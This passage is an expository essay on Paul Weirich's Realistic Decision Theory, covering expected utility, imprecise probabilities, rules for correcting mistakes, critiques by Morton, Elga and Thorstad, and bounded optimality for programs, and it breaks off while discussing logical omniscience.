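# Paul Weirich's Realistic Decision Theory and rules for bounded agents

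## Expected utility and the idealizations Weirich removes

Decision theory studies what an agent should do, given what she believes and wants. Its central principle is that a rational agent picks an option with the greatest expected utility. Theorists usually defend that principle for ideal agents, who reason without error or effort. In *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004), Paul Weirich, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, asks what happens to the principle when agents are fallible, short of information and able to think only so much. Weirich thinks the principle survives in a more general form, which theorists can find by removing the idealizations (simplifying assumptions that are false of real agents) step by step. Morton (2005), who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, describes its aim as rules for the nonideal case that stay close in character to the standard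 ones.

### The usual principle

An option is an act or decision open to the agent in a decision problem. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent wants an outcome or an option, and it covers everything she cares about, money or not. What an option leads to usually depends on facts she does not know, which decision theorists call the state of the world. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

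EU(o) = Σ p(s) × u(o, s)

Here o is the option, p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(o, s) is the utility of taking o if s holds. The sum runs over a list of states, exactly one of which must hold. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives a simple example of a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not. The agent gives rain a probability of 20 percent and values every dollar equally, so the bet's expected utility is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−4) = 6.8. Turning it down is worth 0, so she should take it.

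This form of the formula assumes that the choice does not influence the state. A student's decision to study does influence whether he passes, so in his case the probability that s would hold if he took the option replaces p(s).

Weirich holds that an option's utility should equal its expected utility, a norm that people can violate. Another tradition defines probabilities and utilities as whatever numbers make an agent's preferences maximize expected utility. Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a man so confused about bets on a coin that he bets as if heads had a probability of 60 percent, although past tosses have led him to believe it is 40 percent. A theorist who infers the man's probabilities from his bets will find no mistake, so this approach would be an awkward starting point for a theory about agents who make mistakes. Weirich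 adds, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (2021), that if choices maximize expected utility by definition, then maximizing it cannot explain why they are rational.

### What the principle takes for granted

Even with that settled, the usual principle rests on several assumptions that are false of real people.

- The agent reasons flawlessly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, the axioms of probability commit her to knowing everything that follows logically from what she accepts. She can never be unsure of a theorem, which is the normal condition of anybody doing mathematics.
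- Thinking costs her nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.
- Her probabilities and utilities are exact numbers. Weirich's counterexample is a graduate wondering about medical school, who has no exact figure for her chances there or for the appeal of a physician's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks whether anyone's probability for more than four degrees of global warming by 2080 should be 0.75, and if so, why not 0.75001.
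- Her beliefs and desires are reasonable to begin with. A gambler who feels certain that red is due after a run of black can calculate impeccably from that conviction and lose the rent.
- Some option is best. Suppose a person may name any whole number and receive that many dollars, and that more money is always better for her. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better.

### Removing an idealization

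Weirich answers the objection that the principle is simply wrong about people by explaining what idealizations are for, a subject he discusses in *Change in the Decision Sciences* (2018). An idealization is a control that holds one factor fixed, as an experimenter might, so that the effect of the others shows up clearly.

Weirich draws a comparison with the gas laws. Boyle's law states that P₁V₁ = P₂V₂ when temperature is constant. Removing the assumption of constant temperature gives the combined gas law, P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂. Boyle's law still describes a real tendency, because a larger volume tends to lower the pressure, although a rising temperature can counteract this effect.

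Weirich's first step in decision theory follows the same pattern. He begins with an agent who knows exactly what would follow from each option and so picks the one with the best result. He then lets her be uncertain, so she assigns a probability to each way things might turn out and maximizes expected utility. In the rain bet, an agent who knows that it will rain compares 50 with 0, while one who thinks rain is 20 percent likely compares 6.8 with 0. If the probability of rain is 1, the second calculation reduces to the first. The agent is still required to maximize utility, and the account of an option's utility now covers uncertainty as well.

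The analogy has limits. Anyone with the right equipment can test the combined gas law, whereas Weirich regards principles of rational choice as a priori, so a generalized principle has to be supported by argument. He also assumes that the factors in the model work the same way in the real world, where other factors are present too. Morton gives a reason to worry about this assumption. Ideal theories can recommend actions that people are able to take, but that turn out badly unless followed by others that are too hard for them. The best plan for a drinker with perfect self-control might be to keep a bottle in the house for guests. An ordinary drinker who keeps the bottle but can't leave it alone may end up worse off than if she had ignored the plan.

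I think Weirich can meet this particular worry.

Weirich evaluates an option by everything that would follow from it, including later lapses, so for the ordinary drinker the option with the highest utility is to keep no bottle. Morton's warning then counts against copying ideal agents but not against maximizing utility, at least when the agent can foresee her own lapse.

### Excuses, standards and procedures

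Weirich uses "rational" in its everyday sense, in which an irrational choice deserves blame. Because a good excuse can remove blame, he holds that in the real world a choice that fails to maximize utility is irrational unless the circumstances excuse it, which they often do. The person naming a number has an excuse, because no choice of hers could have been best. So does someone who cannot work out which option is best, or whose decision matters too little to justify the effort. The idealizations rule out such excuses, so the principle applies to ideal agents without exception.

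On this reading, utility maximization is a standard for evaluating decisions. A procedure, by contrast, is a method for reaching a decision, such as reflecting before any important choice. Weirich's *Utility Maximization Generalized* (2008) makes the same distinction. A chess player who finds the best move by instinct meets the standard just as fully as one who calculates it.

Procedures still matter to the standard because they affect what counts as an excuse. Suppose a borrower has to choose between two loans with different fees and interest rates. Without a calculator, she may have a good excuse for taking the slightly worse one. If she has a calculator, she loses that excuse, even if she doesn't use it.

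A theory of rationality needs more than excuses, though, because the rule "maximize utility unless you have a good excuse" is hard to violate and even harder to apply. Weirich also has to explain what rationality still requires of an agent who has a good excuse, and he does so in his treatment of imprecision.

### Imprecise probabilities and utilities

Weirich calls a probability or utility imprecise when no single number accurately represents the agent's attitude. He traces this to a lack of information or experience. Someone who does not know how many tickets a lottery has sold may have no exact utility for holding one, and someone who has never tasted passion fruit may have no exact utility for eating it. More thought will not supply the missing information or experience, so even an ideal agent, who reasons perfectly, can have imprecise attitudes.

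Weirich represents such an agent with a set of pairs, each containing a probability assignment and a utility assignment. If she can say only that the probability of some event lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the set includes assignments across that whole range. Under the principle Weirich defends in the 2021 book, an option is permissible if and only if its expected utility is at least as great as that of every other option on at least one pair in the set. If the set has only one pair, this is the ordinary expected-utility principle.

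Weirich's "permissive principle of choice" descends from a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1952. Weirich also defends Good's rule in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*. The 2008 paper likewise extends utility maximization to agents whose probability and utility assignments are incomplete.

Suppose a bet costs $5 and pays $10 if A is true. For an agent who values every dollar equally, the expected gain in dollars is 10p − 5, where p is the probability of A. This ranges from −$2 when p is 0.3 to $2 when p is 0.7. Taking the bet is better under some probability assignments and refusing it is better under others, so she may do either. At some other prices, the principle allows only one choice. She must accept the bet at $2, because the expected gain is positive across the whole range, and refuse it at $8, because the gain is negative throughout. She may choose either way only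 if the price is from $3 to $7.

Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed the more cautious rule of comparing options by their lowest expected utility. The $5 bet scores −2 and refusing scores 0, so she must refuse. Weirich objects that this rule imposes one attitude to risk on everybody. He prefers to count the risk as part of the bet's outcome, where it lowers the utility for those who dislike it. Suppose the agent minds the risk in the $5 bet as much as losing $2.50. Subtracting $2.50 from every outcome gives an expected gain between −$4.50 and −$0.50, so the permissive principle also requires her to refuse. Someone who does not mind the risk may still bet.

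Weirich uses the same device to explain Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or green. If only the money counts, no probabilities fit these preferences, because red and green would each have to be more probable in the first urn than in the second, yet the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn. The conflict disappears if the extra risk of the second urn also counts against betting on it.

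This approach has two drawbacks. A theorist who can freely add such discounts can make many odd preferences look like utility maximization, and the agent has to evaluate money, risk and everything else at once. Weirich concedes the practical difficulty but replies that firm foundations matter more to decision theory than rules of thumb that are easy to apply.

### Whether the principle permits too much

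Weirich considers a professor who must decide whether to take an administrative post. She prefers neither job, but she is not indifferent between them. If she were, a small pay raise in one would settle the question, and it does not. The permissive principle allows both choices. If she finds this unhelpful, Weirich suspects it is because she senses that more reflection would reveal a preference, perhaps if she vividly imagined the paperwork and the inflexible routine. His principle already requires her to make her attitudes as precise as is warranted before she applies it. If the jobs remain incomparable after that, it is hard to see what would be wrong with choosing either.

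Series of choices are more troublesome. Elga imagines an agent who knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if A is true and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if A is true and loses $10 otherwise. Together they guarantee $5. If p is the probability of A, the first has an expected gain of 15 − 25p, which is negative when p is above 0.6, and the second has an expected gain of 25p − 10, which is negative when p is below 0.4. If her probability for A ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the permissive principle allows her to refuse both bets and so give up a certain $5.

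Elga calls this absurd and names Good's rule among those that allow it. No single probability favors both refusals, so an agent with precise probabilities won't make both. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, published in *Erkenntnis*, disputes that conclusion.

Weirich answers a similar objection in his essay on Good's rule. If the probability of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the rule allows an agent to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it does not. If she buys both, she is sure to lose 20 cents. He replies that she should keep track of the bets she has already made and judge a new one by its effect on her net wealth.

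That is sensible advice, but it does not rule out the second purchase if she cares only about money and values every dollar equally. With only the rain ticket, she gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it does not. If the probability of rain is 0.4, her expected value is −20 cents, the same as with both tickets. So buying the second ticket still maximizes expected utility on one of her probability assignments.

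Weirich's encyclopedia entry suggests a different defense. An agent directly controls each choice as it comes but not the whole series, so each choice should be evaluated separately, and a series is rational if every choice in it is. On this view, an agent in Elga's case may rationally refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that consequence for his own, related rule. Ruling out the refusals would require holding people to the same probabilities from one choice to the next, which he thought too rigid.

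A stricter rule could require the agent to bet as if her probability were the midpoint of its range. The midpoint for the $5 bet is 0.5, so she should pay up to $5 and no more. Elga rejects this as a defense of imprecise probabilities because, if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is odd for it to fix an exact price.

Elga's argument is about perfectly rational agents, and he allows that it doesn't rule out some of the rival rules as guidance for nonideal ones. Weirich cannot rely much on that concession, since he thinks ideal agents may have imprecise probabilities too. Ordinary people can also notice a guaranteed $5. Someone who sees both offers coming and turns both down has no obvious excuse, and a principle that excuses her looks too lenient.

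## Rules for agents who make mistakes

An agent with imprecise probabilities may not have made a mistake, but a gambler who feels certain that red is due has. If he maximizes utility based on that certainty, he will bet his rent money. Telling him to decide as an ideal agent would doesn't help much, because an ideal agent would never have felt certain that red was due. Weirich begins by distinguishing several judgments that people conflate when they call a decision irrational. Morton considers this the most original and interesting idea in *Realistic Decision Theory*.

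### Choices, decisions and recommendations

In Morton's account of the book, a choice is the selection of one act from a list of possibilities, and a decision is the process that leads to that selection. Suppose an investor has plenty of evidence that the stock market is about to crash, but sells her shares because of an ominous horoscope. Selling is the right choice, but her decision is flawed because she relied on the horoscope and ignored the evidence.

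If the market then rises, selling was objectively wrong, but only through bad luck. Someone who sold on the evidence and lost the same amount would have no reason to reproach herself.

A decision can also follow sensibly from bad beliefs. If the investor is a convinced astrologer, her beliefs support selling, however she came by them. Weirich therefore distinguishes recommending a decision from rating it. The recommended decision is the one the agent should make given her mistakes, but a theorist who recommends it may still rate it as irrational. Similarly, a doctor who cannot get a patient to stop smoking may sincerely recommend regular lung scans while still thinking that the patient is behaving foolishly.

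### The two rules

Weirich's rules concern corrigible mistakes, meaning mistakes that the agent is able to correct. (The term is unrelated to "corrigibility" in AI safety, which concerns whether a system accepts correction by others.)

One rule, which could be called "full correction", is for agents who make mistakes but have few limits on their ability to correct them. In Morton's wording, such an agent should decide "in a way that maximizes utility after correcting relevant corrigible mistakes". She reviews her beliefs and her initial evaluations of the possible outcomes, checks how she acquired them and corrects the mistakes she can. Then she maximizes utility in the usual way.

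The other rule is for agents who also have limited powers of thought, and for agents who could think much harder but for whom doing so is not always worthwhile. It requires them to maximize utility after making a reasonable effort to correct the same mistakes, so it can be called the "reasonable effort" rule.

Neither rule applies to mistakes that the agent cannot correct, and Morton lists three kinds. Some mistakes have left the agent with a belief or desire that she now recognizes as reasonable. Weirich describes a person who prefers trains because of an irrational fear of flying and then discovers how comfortable trains are, which is a good reason to prefer them.

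Other mistakes have irreversibly changed the agent's options. A man who sold his house in a panic can see that he was wrong, but he now has to decide where to live without it. The last kind of mistake is a bad habit that the agent cannot change.

### The principle of acceptability

Both rules lead to what Weirich calls the principle of acceptability: a rational decision maximizes utility with respect to circumstances in which the agent's unacceptable mistakes are corrected. One way to write this is to adapt the expected-utility formula:

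EU\*(o) = Σ p\*(s) × u\*(o, s)

Here p\* and u\* are the probabilities and utilities the agent would have if she corrected her unacceptable mistakes and kept the rest. The options are the ones she has now, so getting the house back is not an option for the man who sold it.

Which mistakes are unacceptable depends on the agent's ability to correct them. If she can correct herself freely, every relevant corrigible mistake is unacceptable, and the principle gives the rule of full correction. If her powers are limited, only the mistakes that a reasonable effort would remove are unacceptable, and the principle gives the rule of reasonable effort. If she has made no mistakes, p\* is the same as p and the ordinary principle applies. Weirich again generalizes a rule by removing an idealization, as in the step from Boyle's law to the combined gas law.

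As Morton states it, the principle is a necessary condition for a rational decision, so a decision may meet it and still be irrational. The investor who trusted her horoscope would still sell if she corrected her belief in astrology, because the evidence of a crash would remain. Her act therefore passes the calculation, even though her decision is a bad one.

### A frightened traveller

Suppose a traveller can reach a city by plane or by train. A safe flight is worth 10 to her, a crash −10,000 and the train 0. She is afraid of flying and puts the chance of a crash at 1 percent, while the accident records support a figure of one in ten million. The expected utility of flying is very different on the two figures:

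At 1 percent: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1

At one in ten million: 0.9999999 × 10 + 0.0000001 × (−10,000) ≈ 9.999

Suppose she has the accident records on her desk and a free evening before she must book. Both rules require her to read them, and if she then accepts the lower figure, both recommend flying. If she takes the train without reading them, she has maximized utility by her own estimate, since 0 is better than −90.1. By Weirich's principle, her decision is still irrational, because she could easily have corrected the estimate.

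She does not need to get the probability exactly right. Flying and the train are equally good when 10(1 − p) = 10,000p, so p is about one in a thousand. If an evening's reading brings her estimate down to one in 10,000, flying scores about 9 and she should fly, even though she still overestimates the danger a thousandfold.

The two rules give different advice if reading lowers her estimate only to one in 500. Flying then scores about −10. A long course of therapy might lower the estimate further, but it costs more than one trip is worth to her, so the rule of reasonable effort recommends the train. The rule of full correction ignores that cost and would have her correct her estimate fully and fly.

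Now suppose that she cannot correct her mistake before booking. She may have only two minutes to buy a ticket, or she may already know the accident figures and still feel certain that one flight in a hundred crashes. Both rules then recommend the train.

Morton gives no test for rating that decision, but Weirich's link between irrationality and blame suggests one. If the fear goes back to childhood and has resisted every treatment, she has a good excuse, so the mistake is acceptable and taking the train is rational. If she has ignored the accident records for years and has now run out of time, her excuse is much worse. Taking the train is still her best option given her beliefs, but it depends on a mistake she should have corrected long ago, so a theorist can recommend the train and still rate the decision as irrational.

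For the traveller who comes to like trains, the utilities change. Suppose the scenery and the dining car have raised the train's value to 12. Even with the probability fully corrected, 12 is more than 9.999, so she should take the train, and the fear that first put her on trains no longer matters to the decision.

### When every act is irrational

Morton reports that the principle allows dilemmas in which whatever an agent does will be irrational, though a rational decision is possible for her. The traveller would face one if she stood at the ticket counter with the accident records in her bag and refused to read them. If she took the train, she would be acting on a belief she could correct in a minute. If she flew, she would be accepting what she believes is a 1 percent chance of death for a gain of 10, which is reckless by her own estimate. Both acts are irrational as long as she refuses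 to read the records. The rational decision is to read them and then fly.

Dilemmas may seem to conflict with the maxim that "ought" implies "can", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes as a bridge between facts about people's limits and claims about what they ought to do. If rationality requires the traveller to do something, she should be able to do it. This version of the case is consistent with the maxim because she can still read the records.

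The traveller who neglected the records for years and now has no time to read them is a harder case. She could have avoided her predicament only by acting earlier. Weirich can say that she is to blame for it, much as a person who makes two incompatible promises is to blame for having to break one. But she still has to buy a ticket, and telling her that both tickets are irrational will not help her choose. The separate notion of a recommended decision is useful here because it lets us advise her to take the train.

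### Which mistakes are correctable?

Everything so far depends on the distinction between mistakes an agent can correct and mistakes she cannot. Morton points out that Weirich never defines this distinction precisely, either in absolute terms or relative to what a correction requires of the agent. He adds that Weirich is probably sensible not to try.

Every verdict still assumes some definition of "can correct". The definition determines, for example, whether the traveller can correct her fear if a patient friend would talk her through the statistics, or if hypnosis works for half of those who try it. Under a very generous standard, almost every mistake is corrigible and the rules require nearly as much as the ideal theory did, while under a very strict one, almost nothing is corrigible and people may go on as they are.

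The encyclopedia article distinguishes facts about limits from judgments against a standard. For example, it is a fact that young children cannot run a mile in four minutes, but a judgment that they are not excellent runners. In Weirich's rule for limited agents, "corrigible" seems to be a factual term, but "reasonable effort" involves a judgment. The rule therefore relies on a normative term, "reasonable", that his theory is supposed to explain but does not analyze.

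I don't think this vagueness is a fatal problem. Courts decide many cases easily using the notion of reasonable care, though it has no exact definition. The vagueness also doesn't always affect what the agent should do. If it is uncertain whether an evening's reading would bring the traveller's estimate down to one in 10,000 or one in a million, she should fly either way. The vagueness matters when the possible corrected estimates fall on both sides of one in a thousand.

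Morton criticizes Weirich more strongly for not discussing an agent who can't tell which of her mistakes she can correct and what she would have to give up to correct them. He suspects that Weirich would consider her incurably irrational, but he thinks she "looks a lot like you and me".

The traveller shows how natural this condition is. She believes the chance of a crash is 1 percent, and she does not know which of her beliefs are mistaken. She might leave the estimate alone when ten minutes of reading would change it, or spend years fighting a phobia that will never go away.

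Nobody else can draw up the list for her with much confidence either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Cherniak calculated that a full consistency check on only 140 logically independent beliefs would involve a number of cases with 43 digits, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Complete consistency is therefore beyond anyone. How many beliefs a person can check is an open empirical question, and the article suggests that if people could not check even twelve at once, rationality might not require them to.

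Weirich's later work offers a partial reply. In his 2018 paper, he excuses an agent who cannot identify the best option, and the same leniency should extend to mistakes. If the traveller cannot tell that she could correct her estimate, she has an excuse for not correcting it, so she is not incurably irrational after all.

Knowing little about themselves does not excuse agents who could easily have found out more, just as the borrower who owns a calculator cannot plead that the sums were too hard. Someone who has never asked where her 1 percent came from has no excuse either.

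Weirich can consistently evaluate decisions rather than procedures even though, on Morton's account, a decision is itself a process. He can judge how the investor came to sell without giving her a method for managing her money, just as an examiner can find the error in a student's proof without having a method for discovering proofs.

A more awkward case involves two mistakes that cancel out. Suppose an investor greatly overrates her skill at picking shares and can't be persuaded otherwise. She also overrates the danger of a market crash, a mistake she could correct with an hour's reading. For now, her fear of a crash leads her to keep her savings safely in the bank. Under either rule, she should correct this second mistake and then maximize utility, which would lead her to put all her savings into three companies she has a good feeling about.

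This resembles Morton's worry about ideal plans that go wrong when people can follow only part of them. The drinker who cannot leave a bottle alone can allow for her weakness when she evaluates her options, but the investor can't allow for hers because she doesn't know that she is a bad judge of shares. Weirich can still say that she decided rationally and that her bad result came from a mistake she could not help. That seems right as a judgment of her, but "correct what you can" was still harmful advice for her.

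Morton complains that Weirich has not really provided rules that people can follow to make their best decisions. If Weirich answers that the rules are standards for evaluating decisions, he avoids much of the complaint but gives up some of what the book's subtitle, *Rules for Nonideal Agents in Nonideal Circumstances*, seems to offer. *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (Bermúdez, 2010) describes a general tension of this kind. Making decision theory more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another, and changes that make it better for assessing people may make it worse for guiding action. Bermúdez's example is sticking to a plan over a series of choices.

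### Morton's alternative

In his review, Morton doubts that rules are the right thing to look for and suggests that decision may be like belief. Few philosophers, he writes, think that there are rules for what to believe. They have principles for weighing evidence, less definite ones for gathering it, and still less definite ones for telling which hypotheses deserve attention. These principles are useful, but they don't add up to a set of instructions.

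Morton (2010) gives the positive side of this view in *Human bounds*, a paper in *Realistic standards for decisions*, an issue of the journal *Synthese* that Weirich edited. Morton argues that an account of bounded rationality has to start from detailed facts about how human beings fall short. It should describe desiderata, which are situations that limited agents can hope to achieve, and the virtues of achieving them, rather than give rules that define good responses to a person's limitations. He grants that formal theories of optimal behavior can make enormous demands on thought, but warns against watered-down versions of them.

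For the traveller, a desideratum might be to reach the city without dreading the trip for a week beforehand. The corresponding virtue is whatever capacity lets her do that, perhaps knowing when to stop reading about crashes.

Morton's 2012 book *Bounded Thinking* develops this idea. People cannot normally manage their limitations by adding more calculations to the task they began with. This is a problem for Weirich's rules if a person has to use them as a procedure, because she can also make mistakes in working out which mistakes to correct. Morton's virtues are skills that people can learn, and they respond to the agent's surroundings and her own capacities. They often depend on the moment, so ignoring new evidence may be a virtue when the evidence would distract her and a fault an hour later. Even using a formal theory can be a virtue when it helps. In his summary of the book, Morton adds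 that the conventional norms of thinking are about how to encourage one another to think, not how to think.

Much can be said in Weirich's defence. Advice to ignore evidence when it is distracting is no easier to follow than advice to correct mistakes when they are correctable. The traveller who cannot tell which of her fears she could overcome by reading may be equally unable to tell which articles to skip. Morton's account also needs a way to distinguish a virtue from a lucky habit. He appeals to processes that generally succeed, which would rule out horoscopes, but success has to be measured by what the agent wants, which is what utility is meant to represent.

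The comparison with belief doesn't fully support Morton either. A critic can use a principle for weighing evidence to judge that someone has drawn too strong a conclusion, even if the principle doesn't specify what that person should read next. Critics can use Weirich's principle to assess decisions in the same way. Morton grants that if there are rules for nonideal agents, they will most likely resemble Weirich's.

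The two views still disagree about some cases. Suppose that the traveller's estimate is stuck at 1 percent, and a sensible friend offers to take her credit card and book the flight. By her own figures, accepting the offer is worth −90.1, so under both of Weirich's rules she should refuse and take the train. Morton thinks one virtue of a limited agent is going along with another person's idea for the time being, so he could praise her for handing over the card. Weirich's best answer is that if she trusts her friend enough to do that, she should also trust the friend about the chance of a crash, in which case her estimate was correctable all along. But people with phobias often don't revise their estimates this way, and some board planes on a friend's word while still convinced that they are about to die.

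## The cost of thinking and theories of bounded agents in AI

The rule of reasonable effort allows for the time and trouble it takes to correct a mistake. The other steps in deciding, from listing the options to working out which is best, take time and trouble too. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people cope by satisficing, or taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one that costs nearly $150.

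### Counting the cost of a decision

According to Morton, Weirich's general answer to the apparent conflict between satisficing and utility maximization is that the agent should include the cost of deciding in her calculations. Maximizing utility may then favor a shortcut.

Suppose an agent who chooses between two options immediately has a 0.5 chance of picking the better one. An hour's thought would raise that chance to 0.9 but lower her utility by 3 units. If the options differ in utility by D, the better odds raise her expected utility by 0.4D. This gain equals the loss of 3 when D is 7.5, so she should think if D is 20, where the gain is 8, but choose immediately if D is 5, where the gain is only 2.

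Sometimes no amount of thought would help because no option is best, as when a person can have any number of dollars they name. Morton reports that in such cases Weirich sees satisficing as a generalization of maximization.

Morton objects that if a maximizing argument favors satisficing, maximization no longer controls the decision. He suggests that this loss of control might even be permanent, if a young person could rationally decide, on maximizing grounds, never to maximize again.

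The distinction between standards and procedures weakens this objection somewhat. Weirich does not require people to reach their decisions by calculating utilities, so his theory allows them to use other methods. The lifelong resolution would also be a bad one for most people, who can quickly tell that choosing a house matters more than choosing a bottle of vinegar. But suppose someone makes the resolution for good reasons and years later buys the first adequate house she sees. The resolution maximized utility but the purchase did not, and taking the time and effort of thinking into account doesn't settle whether the purchase was rational.

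### Leaving out what the options share

Weirich's 2018 paper instead tries to reduce the effort of thinking. He imagines an agent who can evaluate an option without effort only if the number of considerations stays below some limit. He has her evaluate only the option's consequences, meaning events that would occur if she took it and that she could prevent by taking another. In the standard model, she would evaluate everything that would be true if she took the option, including the whole past.

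His example is John, who is deciding whether to exercise. John cares only about being healthy and being wise. He will be wise whatever he does, but he will be healthy only if he exercises. Writing IU for the utility of something considered in itself, his two options compare as follows:

U(exercise) = IU(healthy) + IU(wise)

U(no exercise) = IU(not healthy) + IU(wise)

Both options include wisdom, so John can leave it out of the comparison. If he values health at 6, its absence at 0 and wisdom at 10, the full totals are 16 with exercise and 10 without it. Leaving out wisdom reduces them to 6 and 0, but exercise is still better by 6.

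The shortcut works only if what John leaves out does not affect the value of the consequences. Weirich considers a possible counterexample, a man who wants to be the first king of Antarctica. Becoming king is worth much less to him if the continent has already had one, so the past seems to matter. Weirich replies that the man should use what he knows of the past to describe the consequence. If there has been no earlier king, the consequence is that he becomes the first, and he can evaluate that without considering the past further.

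The model still assumes that the agent can identify the relevant considerations without effort. John knows from the start that exercise affects his health and not his wisdom. But someone deciding whether to move to another city would spend most of their effort finding out what the move would change.

### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether an hour of thought is worthwhile also takes thought. Thorstad illustrates the resulting regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick a sum, or first choose a way to deliberate about it. She could also deliberate about which way to choose, and so on without end. Each new problem is harder than the last, so if she had to solve them all before acting, she would never save anything.

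One response, which Thorstad calls indirection, judges an action by the deliberation that produced it. Simon held that "behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." Some theorists extend this idea to the regress. They prove that the series of problems converges to a limit, and the best option in that limit determines what is rational at every lower level.

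Thorstad objects that indirection gives a single verdict where several are needed. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Evidence suggests that they know they may be wrong. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so their policy on when to check may be rational. If someone bets on 10 cents because of that policy, indirection implies that the bet is rational too.

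Weirich also evaluates the decision itself, so a good procedure is not enough to make it rational. Because he allows excuses, he can still reach the same verdict as Simon. He could accept the traveller's hotel booking as rational, for example, because it may matter too little to justify a longer search. The bet on the ball is harder to excuse if a lot of money depends on it, because a few seconds of arithmetic would correct the mistake.

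Another response, weakening, lowers the standard. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if it is good enough, even if a better one is available. This fits the shopper choosing a vinegar. Slote also applies it to a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad can't see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity. Weakening also doesn't stop the regress, because a satisficer still has to decide what counts as good enough. Weirich lets people settle for less than the best only if they have an excuse, which the seller doesn't have.

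Thorstad's own proposal, level separation, applies a maximizing standard to actions and, separately, to ways of deliberating. The effort of a longer search is a reason against searching longer but not against booking the better hotel room, so the traveller deliberated rationally and then booked irrationally. Likewise, the buyer of the first adequate house deliberated rationally and then chose irrationally. On most views people face only the first few levels of the regress, and they don't need one solution that covers all of them. At a very high level, it may be rational not to deliberate at all.

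Weirich is closest to this view, since he too keeps maximization and evaluates decisions directly. He and Thorstad differ over excuses. Thorstad describes a mother who takes out too large a loan because she is preoccupied with feeding her children and keeping the lights on. She can't repay it, and the family is evicted. Thorstad considers her deliberation rational but the loan irrational, because her family can rightly blame her for it. Weirich also links irrationality to blame, but he could say that she has a very good excuse.

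Part of this dispute is about the word "irrational". Weirich can agree that the loan failed to maximize utility, and Thorstad agrees that the mother had good reason to think about other things. Neither says when she should stop thinking, a question that designers of artificial agents have to settle.

### Judging programs instead of decisions

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian 1995) begins from a proposal much like Weirich's line on satisficing. I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent maximizes expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. In chess, such an agent would do whichever calculations led to the best move within the time limit. Finding those calculations could itself take a very large amount of computation, and might be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate the whole program that makes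 the decisions.

Let M be a machine and L the set of programs it can run. The machine will face some environment e, with probability p(e). V(l, M, e) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in that environment. A bounded-optimal program is one for which the average utility is greatest:

l\* = argmax Σ p(e) × V(l, M, e), for l in L

The sum is over the environments, and "argmax" denotes the program with the highest total. A bounded-optimal program thus does at least as well overall as any other program the machine can run.

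This avoids the regress because V already includes the effects of thinking. If a chess program thinks for too long, its clock runs out and it loses. The designer doesn't need to add a separate penalty for thinking, and the program doesn't need to do further reasoning about whether the time it takes is justified. Some program can also meet the standard. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best, even though no computer can always find the perfect move in time.

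Russell and Subramanian work out some simple cases, including a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. In another example, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline will fall at a random moment in the next ten seconds. If the agent runs only the 7-second procedure, it has a 0.3 chance of finishing, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs all three, from fastest to slowest, and uses the best result it has at the deadline, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as if it ran only the 5-second procedure.

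When each second of running time instead reduces net value by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the value of its result and t is its running time in seconds. The agent who was deciding whether to think for an hour did the same calculation.

However, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design.

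Bounded optimality also leaves out much of what interests Weirich. The best chess program may lose a game through a move that one more second of thought would have prevented. Bounded optimality does not evaluate that move separately, whereas Weirich would ask whether the player could reasonably have corrected the mistake. Bounded optimality also judges beliefs only by their results. On this view, a gambling program that treats red as due after a run of black is defective only if the habit lowers its utility across its environments.

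### Betting on the digits of pi

Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of pi raises a different problem. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or an option that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit. She almost certainly cannot compute the digit. If she also cannot predict it better than chance, it is sensible to treat 0 and 1 as equally likely and take the 0.6.

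Standard theory cannot recommend this, because it assumes logical omniscience, or certainty about every logical and mathematical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains why. If the digit is 1, that is a mathematical truth, and every mathematical truth follows from "1 + 1 = 2". Under the laws of probability, a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

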